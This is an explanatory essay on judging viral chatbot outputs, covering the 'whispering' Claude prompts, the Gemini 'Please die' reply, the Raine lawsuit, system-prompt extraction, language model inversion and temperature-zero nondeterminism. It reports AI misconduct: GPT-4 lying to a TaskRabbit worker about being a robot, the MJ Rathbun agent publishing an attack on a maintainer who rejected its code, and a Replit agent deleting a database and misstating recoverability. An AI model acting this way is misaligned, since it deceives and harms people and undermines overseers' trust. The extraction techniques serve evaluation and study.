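- Another ran Samin's messages at temperature zero and sometimes got a refusal, sometimes an answer.
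- A third found that Claude went back to describing itself as an AI assistant whenever deletion came up, but had used Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus.
- A fourth asked about scrutiny in neutral terms, in two fresh conversations, and found the model unbothered and rather doubtful about the idea.
- A fifth reported that the whisper and the request for a story were enough without the rest, and that GPT-4 also responded to the bare request for a story.

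The first of these commenters had promised the whispering Claude that the conversation would stay private, so nobody else could check the transcript. None of them reported how many attempts they made. The results still suggest that the character was fairly easy to get, at least from Opus, and that the prompt made a difference.

One critic thought the phrase about somebody watching had produced the character's sense of being trapped. Samin agreed that the idea of monitoring was in his prompt, but thought the rest of the character was consistent across conversations. In a later exchange he wrote that this wasn't Claude's default character, and that Opus wouldn't claim to be conscious if somebody just asked it for code. He said the model played the character very coherently, and that the character identified itself with the language model. He also said he could get it without the whisper or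 any mention of an observer, and that similar prompts didn't produce such a character in ChatGPT.

If Samin is right about ChatGPT, the prompt alone doesn't explain the result, and Anthropic's training also played a part. His critics could answer that any capable model can imitate the many stories about frightened, captive machines. The published conversations fit both views, but they rule out the reading that spread most easily, that Claude announced its fear of death without being asked for anything like it.

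### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document about the model's risks. The card described a test in which the model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Boing Boing (2023) reproduced the steps. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. The model, "when prompted to reason out loud", wrote that it shouldn't reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the results.

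The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested GPT-4 before its release, ran the experiment. It later published a transcript with account details and the exact wording of some prompts blacked out. *The TaskRabbit example* marks whether each piece of text came from the model, the software around it or a researcher. The evaluators helped the model past obstacles that seemed trivial because they wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond what it could manage alone.

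| Part of the episode | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The plan to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service | The researchers' prompt |
| A TaskRabbit login, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 | The researchers' prompt |
| The job description and the offer of $20 | The model |
| Clicking, typing and taking screenshots | A researcher, following the model's commands |
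| The idea of asking the worker for help with the login CAPTCHA | A researcher, who replaced the model's own reasoning |
| The decision to hide that it was a robot, and the excuse | The model |

The worker finished the original job by 7:28 in the evening, when he reported that the 2Captcha account was ready. The model tried to log in and met another CAPTCHA. It wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself, which wouldn't have worked. The researcher replaced this with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent him a request for help, and he solved one puzzle. He asked whether he was dealing with a robot only when a second puzzle appeared. Without the researcher's hint, he probably would never have asked in that run.

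The prompt also contributed to the lie. It gave the model a false human name, so the worker already thought he was talking to Mary. Its explanation for why the model couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, that it couldn't process images, is close to the excuse about poor eyesight. But the visible part of the prompt contains no instruction to deceive anybody. The transcript presents both the reasoning about an excuse and the excuse itself as the model's own text.

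The deception didn't achieve much. The worker sent his second answer, and the model gave him five stars and a 10% tip. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model tried to submit the answer. The researcher then ended the test to avoid bothering the worker again.

Early reporters had only the system card to work from. Vice quoted its opening description, in which the model messages a worker to get a CAPTCHA solved. Boing Boing concluded that GPT-4 could reason for itself and make excuses when it wanted to accomplish something. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, has a one-sentence summary in which GPT-4 poses as a visually impaired person and contacts the worker. This summary leaves out the researchers' help and suggests the wrong order of events, because the worker had opened the account and solved a puzzle before the model claimed to be visually impaired.

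Futurism made the opposite mistake from the incident database, whose readers would think that the model had arranged the whole thing. Futurism reported that the model "was prompted" to hide being a robot and make up an excuse, so its readers would think that humans had ordered the lie. In the transcript, these are the model's own words. The confusion may have come from the system card's phrase about prompting the model to reason out loud, which means that somebody asked for the reasoning, not that they supplied it.

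People repeated the simpler version of the story for years. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, an essay on Substack, quotes a later retelling in which GPT-4 hired a human through TaskRabbit and "then lied about it". The essayist wondered how a program that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA had got through a payment system. A search for an explanation led to computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's analysis of the evaluators' first report. The transcript shows that the researchers had supplied the payment card and that one of them was doing the clicking.

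Critics can get the details wrong too. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute correctly point out that the researchers suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. They also write that the prompts and transcript aren't public, although the Alignment Research Center had released a redacted version. They are partly right, because the opening instructions are redacted. Those instructions set the overall objective as "ARA" (autonomous replication and adaptation), which roughly means that an AI system gathers resources, copies itself and copes with obstacles. Outsiders can't tell whether the redacted instructions encouraged secrecy.

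The finding is narrower than the popular story but still worth knowing. In a situation people had set up for it, a model released in 2023 wrote a false statement to a stranger to get a task done, apparently without being told to lie. One run can't show how often it would have done so.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands any new code. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog, accusing him of prejudice against AI contributors and attributing his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple".

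The output was public, but hardly anyone knew its context. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to attack him. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which keeps a description of an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, and Shambaugh acknowledged that he didn't know what this one contained. He asked whoever had deployed the agent to come forward with the file and the name of the model. Willison (2026) wrote on 12 February that the agent seemed autonomous enough to answer the rejection with a link to its own blog post. Gizmodo was more doubtful, and noticed an earlier blog entry, titled "Today's Topic", that looked like a template.

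Shambaugh then reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub, the site where it submitted code. He found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, since a person would have had to sleep. It doesn't show who chose the subject of the post, because an operator could have chosen it and told the agent in one short message in the seventh hour.

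The operator came forward anonymously a few days later. According to the statement Shambaugh quotes, they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog frequently and manage its own reminders. When it reported other people's comments, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional".

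One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It stands between two denials, so the operator presumably left out the word "not". Quoted on its own, even word for word, the sentence could be mistaken for a confession.

The operator also published the personality file. It begins by telling the agent that it isn't a chatbot, is important, and is a "scientific programming God". It then tells the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down", it warns the agent not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". But it also recommends charm over cruelty and includes "Don't be an asshole" in its only real rule.

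| Evidence | Reading it supported |
|---|---|
| The blog post alone | The agent attacked a person after a routine rejection |
| The 59 hours of activity | Software ran almost continuously, with the source of the idea unknown |
| The operator's account and the personality file | The agent followed a combative character description, with standing orders to blog and to answer critics without asking |

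With the third reading, the post looks much less like a coding assistant attacking someone for no apparent reason. The file gave the agent a high opinion of itself and instructions to push back, and the operator had told it to handle critics alone. A model that treated the rejection as bullying could have written the attack while following these instructions fairly closely. But it had no known instruction to research Shambaugh or question his motives, so the model still chose a particularly nasty way of pushing back.

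All this depends on the operator's honesty. The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, so whoever wrote it controlled the account, but they may not have been truthful. The agent had also posted a copy of the file, which matched the operator's except for a few missing lines at the end, but this isn't independent confirmation because the operator could publish on the same blog. Shambaugh's well-informed guess was a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent.

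Even if the file is real, the operator may not have written all of it. The file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator couldn't tell when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. They suspected the agent had picked up changes after they connected it to Moltbook. Shambaugh thought some lines sounded human, such as the misspelt one about the First Amendment, while others sounded like a model. If the agent wrote the aggressive lines, the operator was negligent but didn't tell it to be combative.

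Nobody is likely to settle this now. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so the model that wrote the post is unknown. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator also deleted the virtual machine the agent ran on. A researcher could put the published file into a fresh agent and reject its code, but would have to guess the model, the memory and everything the agent had read beforehand.

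Retellings altered details here too. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reprints the file, but its summary quotes "don't back down" and "speak up" where the file has "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". Anyone who copied the instructions from the summary would be testing different words. Ars Technica attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later apologised.

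### What a prompted output can still show

Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a capability, which is what a system is able to do, from a propensity, which is its tendency to do it. An output that somebody asked for can still be good evidence of a capability. If a model writes a working phishing email when a user asks for one, then it can write phishing emails, and criminals will ask for them. Summerfield and colleagues object to strong claims based on anecdotes, but they accept that single examples can illustrate what a model is able to do.

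They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. The performance doesn't show that the actor is violent in real life. This is a fair objection to reading Shanahan's transcript as a record of Claude's private thoughts. It works less well for an agent with a blog and an internet connection, because its writing reaches real people. Shambaugh similarly said that if a man breaks into your house, it hardly matters whether he is a career criminal or just trying out burglary.

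A harmful answer to a leading question can still be a defect. Suppose a user with diabetes types, "I feel fine now, so I can stop taking my insulin, can't I?", and the chatbot agrees. People who want reassurance often ask questions this way, and a chatbot that agrees with them could kill someone. The leading wording explains the bad answer but doesn't excuse it, and the developer can use it to decide which kind of question to test.

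The same argument applies, less strongly, to the whispering Claude. Shanahan knew what he was doing, but a lonely user might get similar replies by asking kind questions over several evenings. In one reply the model credited its openness to "a perceptive and sympathetic human like yourself", and in another it thanked Shanahan for creating a safe space. A user who believed this might feel responsible for keeping the model alive. Whether or not anything in the model is afraid, a developer could reasonably decide that its product shouldn't talk to users this way.

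A claim that a chatbot is defective still needs the context, because the context determines what a good reply would have been. A chatbot that repeats "I do not want to be deleted" when a user dictates it, or gives the line to a robot in a story, has responded correctly. If the user asked for help with a cancelled subscription and the chatbot used the same words to plead with them to stay, the reply is a defect in the company's product, even if the cause is a personality setting left on by mistake.

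## How can the conversation and the hidden instructions be recovered?

A user who posts a chatbot screenshot can usually retrieve much more of the conversation than it shows, unless they have deleted the conversation. The app keeps the earlier messages, the provider has a copy on its servers, and the large providers let users publish or download parts of that copy. For each of these records, a researcher needs to know whether the user could have altered it and how much of the context it contains.

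| Record | Could the user have altered it? | How much of the context it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Yes, in seconds | Whatever fits on the screen |
| Screen recording | Yes, with more effort | The visible conversation, if the user scrolls through all of it |
| Share link | Not the model's words, but the user chooses what to share | Some or all of the visible messages, and few hidden instructions |
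| Account export | Yes, after downloading it | Saved conversations, often with settings and model names |
| Provider log | No | Potentially everything the model received, while the provider keeps it |

The table is ordered roughly from the weakest record to the strongest, but an account export doesn't fit neatly into that order. It usually contains more than a share link, but the user receives it as ordinary files and can edit them before passing them on. A share link stays on the provider's website. It makes sense to ask for both and check the export against the link.

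A researcher can match a ChatGPT share link to the original conversation in the user's data export. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the export includes a file that lists each share link next to the ID of the conversation it came from. If the public page and the export contain the same messages, the user probably hasn't tampered with those messages, but they could still have edited parts of the export that the public page doesn't show, such as a setting. The researcher can reduce that risk by watching over a video call while the user downloads and opens the export.

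According to *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, Portable AI Memory's technical guide to the export files as they stood in February 2026, the files record each message's time, its origin (user, assistant, system or tool) and sometimes the name of the model. They also link each message to the one before it and to any that follow, which matters because a conversation can branch. When a user edits an old message or asks for another reply, ChatGPT starts a new branch at that point and displays one branch at a time.

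Someone might ask for a hundred replies to the same harmless question, get one alarming answer and share it. The share link is genuine, but readers are likely to think the user asked once. If the export still has the other 99 replies, it shows how rare the alarming one was. None of the four companies compared below explains in its help pages whether a share link includes abandoned branches.

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says an export can take up to seven days to arrive and can't restore deleted chats, so it helps to request one early. If the user requests it from ChatGPT's settings, the download link expires after 24 hours. People with Business or Enterprise accounts have to ask whoever runs their workspace for an export.

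According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the export includes custom instructions, and previous versions still appear in a user's chat history after a change. So if someone gave ChatGPT a strange personality and switched it off after posting the screenshot, their account may still hold the old wording.

Memory is harder to recover because it keeps changing. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the feature can draw on past chats, saved notes, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. A "Sources" list may appear under a reply and show what contributed to it, such as an old chat, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. The user should save a copy of the list the same day, because the same question may bring up different memories a week later.

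A provider's log could contain the whole context, including the system prompt and the exact version of the model, but outsiders rarely see one, and it may not be kept. xAI (2025) promises in its consumer FAQ to remove deleted Grok conversations from its systems within 30 days, unless it has separated them from the account or must keep them for safety, security or legal reasons. The same limit applies to Grok's Private Chat. Deleting a conversation may therefore destroy the best evidence that it happened.

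### What share links leave out

A share link may not include the full conversation, because companies differ in what they include. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* describes Claude's links, and Google's help text describes Gemini's. Parts of Google's text may be out of date, since it still mentions Gemini Advanced, a subscription name Google has dropped. xAI's FAQ dates from May 2025.

| Chatbot | Messages | Files | Hidden instructions |
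|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The whole conversation or a single reply | Images and uploaded files can appear | Leaves out custom instructions and the list of memory sources |
| Claude | Every message sent before sharing | Leaves out attached files and raw data from connected tools | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Gemini | One prompt and its reply, or the entire chat | Shows uploaded images | Shows the name of a Gem (a customised version of Gemini), and its instructions if the user agrees |
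| Grok | The conversation | xAI doesn't say | xAI doesn't say |

A user could write custom instructions telling ChatGPT to answer every question as a frightened machine, then ask for a pasta recipe and share the conversation. Visitors would see the real question and reply on OpenAI's website but not the instructions, and most would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had responded this way unprompted. The researcher therefore also needs to see the user's settings, which usually means relying on a screenshot or an export.

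Claude's links have a different gap, which is that visitors can't open uploaded documents. If someone uploads a story about a captive robot and types "What do you think of this?", a visitor can read the question and the answer but not the story, which would explain a lot about the answer. The user has to supply the file separately, and the visitor has no easy way to confirm that it is the same one.

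Some shared links include only a small part of the conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, a June 2026 page since replaced, explained that a link made with the button under a reply includes only that reply. Gemini's option to share a single exchange also includes the prompt, but it would still leave out a role-play that the user set up ten messages earlier. Before relying on any link, a researcher should ask the user whether it includes the conversation from the first message.

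Grok's users can choose a persona, and xAI's examples include an "unhinged" one that may be objectionable or offensive. Anyone investigating an abusive reply from Grok should therefore find out which persona was selected.

Shared chats can also change or disappear. A ChatGPT user can update a shared conversation to include later messages, and links made inside a company workspace can add new messages automatically. Google deletes Gemini links after six months by default, or sooner if the user deletes any part of the chat. It is safest to save a complete, dated copy of the page on the first visit. According to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, outside archives may keep copies of a chat even after the user turns off its link, so they are worth searching when a link no longer works.

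### Gemini and "Please die"

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was asking Gemini for help with homework about ageing adults while his sister Sumedha sat next to him. Gemini called him a waste of time and a burden on society in a reply that began "This is for you, human" and ended "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reprints the reply, which came with a share link.

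A Reddit user soon posted screenshots and a link to the conversation. The poster wrote that their brother had received the reply after about 20 prompts on the welfare of elderly adults, according to Morales's *Gemini AI tells the user to die*. TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* identified the poster as the student's sister.

The link changed how people judged the screenshot. One commenter on Morales's article wrote that, without the conversation, it was easy to imagine somebody goading the chatbot into such a reply. The conversation contained no visible request for a story, an insult or a dictated sentence. The page was on Google's website, so the student couldn't have faked the abuse by editing the text in his browser.

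Google then confirmed the reply. It told reporters that "large language models can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this one had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. The confirmation is good evidence that the reply was real, because it embarrassed the company. But it explains almost nothing, since Google didn't identify a cause and "non-sensical" isn't a very good description of a fluent, grammatical reply addressed to the reader.

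Few news stories mentioned how odd the last prompt was. Copies posted at the time show two true-or-false questions run together, one about children living with grandparents and one about how people's social networks change with age, with a question number, "(1 point)" and the word "Listen" between them. In *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user argued that the student had been cheating on an online test and had accidentally pasted in extra text from the web page. The user thought Gemini had recognised this and responded appropriately.

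The first half of that argument is plausible, since "(1 point)" looks like part of a quiz, but a shared chat can't show whether the student was breaking any rules. There is no evidence for the second half, and Gemini's reply doesn't mention a test or cheating. The student told CBS News that he had been asking how to prevent elder abuse and help elderly people, and that "nothing" should have warranted the response. His account fits the visible prompts whether or not they came from a quiz.

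Another theory, based on the word "Listen", was that the student had secretly given Gemini spoken instructions that the shared page didn't display. A commenter under Morales's article pointed to another post in the thread as evidence that somebody might have added prompts by audio. A more ordinary explanation is that "Listen" was the label of a button that reads the question aloud. Online tests often have these buttons, and copying the page also copies their labels. This would explain why the word appears just before the second question.

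The link alone can't rule out hidden audio. Google's help text covers what happens to uploaded images in a shared chat, but not audio. If the student had used a Gem, its name should have appeared, at least under the rules Google now describes. Google's statement is better evidence against hidden input. The company could check its own records and had good reason to mention a trick if it found one, yet it treated the reply as a failure of the model. The statement is too brief to show how carefully anyone checked.

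Screenshots of even worse replies appeared on 15 November. Posts quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, show that an X user called Snazzah had opened the shared conversation and continued it. In reply to the message "But I don't want to", Gemini said that "it would be best for everyone if you did". Another version of the reply included the words "Just do it". Without knowing that Snazzah had continued the conversation, many readers would assume that the student was pleading with the chatbot.

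This matters because Gemini's new replies followed a message in which the assistant had already told the user to die, and a model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it. The replies are evidence that Gemini could keep up the abuse once it had started, which is a serious fault in its own right, but they reveal very little about why it started. PPC Land also contradicts itself about the three drafts Gemini offered. It describes all three as harmful in one passage but reports in another that the third gave suitable crisis resources.

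PPC Land quotes a more useful claim from another X user, sasuke_420, who found that the bad replies came up "pretty often" when the prompt ended with an extra space, and that waiting briefly or switching accounts stopped them. If this person was resending the student's last homework prompt, this would be strong evidence that the visible text was enough to produce the abuse, without hidden audio. But PPC Land doesn't identify the message or give the number of attempts. Google may also have been changing the system that day, which would explain why waiting helped.

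The link therefore showed what the student had visibly typed and what Gemini had replied. It did not show whether the reply was caused by the jumbled quiz text, the long run of questions about abuse, the extra space or bad luck in sampling. Morales wondered whether the subject had unsettled Gemini or Gemini was tired of doing homework, but there is no evidence that the model had such moods.

### A court case about selected excerpts

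When the stakes are high, the people who hold the record of a private conversation may disagree about how much of it the public should see. Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had been confiding in ChatGPT. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of selling a defective product. The suit alleges that the chatbot gave detailed suicide instructions to a minor, according to Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

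The family gave reporters parts of the transcripts. PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny* quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that it was his only friend. It then quotes 39 words of the 384-word answer, in which the chatbot contrasted itself with Adam's brother and called itself "still your friend". The Raines' lawyer, J. Eli Wade-Scott, argued that the chatbot had "relentlessly validated" everything Adam said.

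OpenAI disputes this account. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint "included selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders couldn't read them. It argued in its filing that a "full reading" of the chat history shows that ChatGPT didn't cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

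Jay Edelson, another of the family's lawyers, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and said the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI reported in a December update that the Raines wanted only part of the transcripts to stay sealed. This makes it harder to argue that the family was trying to hide the rest, although the update doesn't describe the part they wanted sealed.

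Both sides could be quoting the transcripts accurately. A count of a hundred referrals to help leaves out what the chatbot wrote in the worst conversations, and a reader can't tell from extracts how typical those conversations were. Readers would need every exchange on the subject, in order and with dates, to see whether the referrals became rarer and what came straight after them. Even that might not settle what caused Adam's death, which depends on much more than the chats.

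Courts can give people access to provider records that an ordinary researcher would never get. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', partly to deal with shared questions about discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The cases were still at an early stage that August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

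### How hidden instructions become public

Even a full transcript of the visible conversation usually lacks the system prompt. The easiest way to find it is to check whether the company has published it. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began posting Grok's on GitHub in May 2025. A version history is especially useful because the researcher can look up the wording in use on the day of the viral reply.

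The published text may still be incomplete. Willison pointed out in May 2025 that Anthropic's version left out the instructions for tools such as web search, which can be much longer than the rest of the prompt. The code for open-source chatbots often includes the prompt, but whoever runs the service can change the prompt without updating the public copy. In the Shambaugh case, the agent's personality file became public only because the operator released it.

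People also get chatbots to repeat their hidden instructions. The result can be accurate, but a language model can just as easily invent convincing instructions. In February 2024 the technology analyst Dylan Patel posted on X what he said was ChatGPT's system prompt, with a screenshot and a text file. Close to two million people saw the post. The text included rules on the race and gender of people in generated images, as well as instructions such as "Never write a summary with more than 80 words". Patel said that instructions like these had made ChatGPT worse over the previous six months.

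Patel invited others to try the same request, and many who did got a long block of instructions that stayed much the same from one attempt to the next. Most of it explained how to use tools, including a rule against imitating artists whose latest work was from after 1912. But the provocative lines about race, summaries and recipes weren't there. Patel had also posted a video of the request working, and the text in it matched what everyone else was getting rather than his own screenshot.

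Patel's request therefore produced something stable, but it didn't support the text he had published. Near copies of the disputed lines had appeared on Reddit on 7 October 2023, four months earlier. Patel may have found an old text, checked that the request still produced some instructions, and posted the old version without comparing the two. The Reddit text could have been a forgery, or an accurate copy of a prompt that OpenAI had since changed. OpenAI might also have been testing different prompts on different users, though this wouldn't explain why Patel's video and screenshot differed.

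The episode suggests three tests for any text that a chatbot presents as its instructions. The first is whether the same text comes back in fresh conversations, preferably in different accounts with memory turned off. A model copying from its context can give each token a probability close to 1. If that probability is 0.9999, the chance of repeating 500 tokens exactly is 0.9999^500, or about 95%. If the model is inventing the text and gives each token a probability of 0.9, the chance of a second identical copy is roughly one in 10^23. This test needs ordinary sampling, because at a temperature of zero a model may also repeat invented text.

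The second test is to ask different questions. If text appears only after a question about secret political rules, the model may have made it up in response to the suggestion. In the ChatGPT case, people who removed the product's name from the request got nearly the same text, which made it more believable. A researcher can also test whether the chatbot behaves as the instructions would predict. The stable version included the line "Do not create more than 1 image, even if the user requests more", so a user could test it by asking for two images. A long summary would be evidence against the 80-word rule, though models sometimes ignore their instructions.

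The third test is outside confirmation from the company, its published code, or an employee who knows the text. The first two tests can show that the words have a stable source, but not where that source is.

When a model repeats a text in nearly the same words, the source is normally a hidden system prompt, but it can also be training, as with Claude's "soul document". In late November 2025 Richard Weiss, a writer on the forum LessWrong, published this long text about Claude's character and values, which he had obtained from Claude Opus 4.5. When he had the model reproduce a section ten times, the wording hardly changed. A few days later Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document used to train the model. She added that the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate, though most were fairly faithful. Anthropic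 published its own text in January 2026 as Claude's constitution.

Claude had learned the document well enough to recite much of it without having it in the context. A researcher who knows the system prompt can test whether a line caused a strange reply by removing it and running the conversation again, but nobody outside the company can remove a document from the model's training. One way to check whether text came from the system prompt or from training is to use the API with no system prompt. If the same text still comes back, the model probably learned it in training.

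### Why not ask the chatbot?

Many users ask a chatbot why it wrote a disturbing reply. The model writes its explanation as it writes anything else, by continuing the text in its context. It can reread the reply, but this gives it about as much information as a stranger would get from reading it. It normally has no record of the other tokens it might have chosen or of the calculation behind the ones it did choose. Its answer is still usually clear, and people tend to trust it because it comes from the system that made the mistake.

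The journalist Benj Edwards made a similar case in an August 2025 essay for Ars Technica, reposted by Creative Collaboration as *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025). Edwards pointed out that a chatbot often consists of several systems. OpenAI, for example, uses separate moderation models, and the model that writes the replies has no information about what they will block. A chatbot's explanation of its own mistakes can also change each time somebody asks, because random sampling affects it like any other reply.

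The wording of a question can also influence the model's answer. Edwards gave the example of Jason Lemkin, an investor whose database Replit's AI coding agent had deleted. When Lemkin asked whether he could restore the data, the agent said he couldn't, but he tried anyway and it worked. Edwards thought Lemkin's worried wording had probably encouraged the pessimistic answer. That is a guess, but the agent was certainly wrong about a feature of the product it was part of.

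*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also gives direct evidence that a model's explanation can differ from what it did. Anthropic researchers examined the calculations inside Claude as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people.

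Edwards went a little too far in denying that language models have any self-knowledge behind their explanations. In later experiments, Anthropic researchers planted a concept in Claude's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A method this unreliable in the laboratory is still a poor way to investigate a screenshot.

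A chatbot's explanation can still provide a lead. If it mentions an instruction to be blunt, the researcher can look for one in the user's settings or the published prompt, and if it mentions a file, the researcher can ask to see it. The explanation remains unverified until someone finds what it refers to.

### Working backwards from the output

Some researchers have trained models to infer a hidden prompt from another model's output, a task known as language model inversion. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, used the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token. These depend on the prompt, so they contain clues about it. For example, a question about French cooking makes thousands of food-related words slightly more likely, including many that the model never writes.

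The researchers ran a large set of prompts through Llama 2 and recorded, for each prompt, the probability that each of the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would come first in the reply. They then trained a second model to turn each list of probabilities back into the prompt. It recovered 27% of new prompts exactly. Its inexact guesses also had much in common with the originals, with a score of 78 out of 100 on a measure of shared tokens. When an API disclosed only some of the probabilities, the researchers could reconstruct the rest by making many extra requests.

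*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) describes a later method that uses only the text of ordinary replies, but it needs dozens of them, all produced under the same hidden prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) returns to probabilities, using those from many successive tokens instead of just the first. Its rate of exact recovery was two to three and a half times that of earlier methods, and in one test the rate rose from 17% to 60%.

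These results don't help much with a viral screenshot. The 2023 method used 32,000 token probabilities for a single position, whereas a screenshot shows only the token the software picked. The large providers often don't disclose token probabilities for their newest models. A researcher could collect dozens of new replies through the app, but only under the current hidden instructions, which may differ from those that produced the original reply.

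The prompts in this research were also mostly short, but the context of a viral reply may include a system prompt of several thousand words, a personality setting and 20 earlier exchanges. Many different contexts could lead to the same alarming paragraph. An inversion model would still produce a fluent guess at the prompt, which someone could also post online.

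## Why does the same prompt give different answers, and how many attempts are enough?

Once a researcher has recovered as much of the context as possible, they can run it repeatedly and count how often the behaviour appears. Sampling explains most of the variation between replies. But hosted services can give different answers even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most likely token. One of the people who reran Samin's "whispers" prompt found this.

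### Arithmetic, server load and near-ties

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,230 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 after each addition and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds long lists of numbers for every token it writes, and small rounding differences reach the final scores.

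The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A provider processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch grows with traffic. When the batch is small, parts of the chip would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits each long sum between them and combines the partial totals. When the batch is large, each part of the chip computes whole sums on its own. The same message can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

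The most likely token usually stays the most likely, so the output doesn't change, but it can change when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compares two answers a model gave to the same question at temperature zero. At the point where the answers split, the first run had "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In the second run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The runs therefore produced different words, and every later token had different text before it.

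In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

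Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a chip finish. Thinking Machines showed that this explanation is incomplete by multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip and getting exactly the same result each time. It quoted a passage from the paper by Yuan and colleagues as an example of the older explanation, but the two teams' experiments don't conflict, because Yuan's team varied batch size, among other things.

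Yuan and colleagues ran four small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) on mathematics and programming problems, using 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. In BF16, a common low-precision number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 set-ups, equivalent to about three problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on average. The two models that answer without first writing out their reasoning varied by less than two points on the same test.

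Using FP32, which keeps many more digits than BF16, nearly solved the problem. On a larger set of mathematics questions, 2.2% of the reasoning model's answers diverged between set-ups in FP32, compared with over 90% in BF16. But FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. The remedy from Thinking Machines also slows replies. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. The remedy fixes the variation only on one kind of chip, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), so a provider that uses several kinds could still return different answers.

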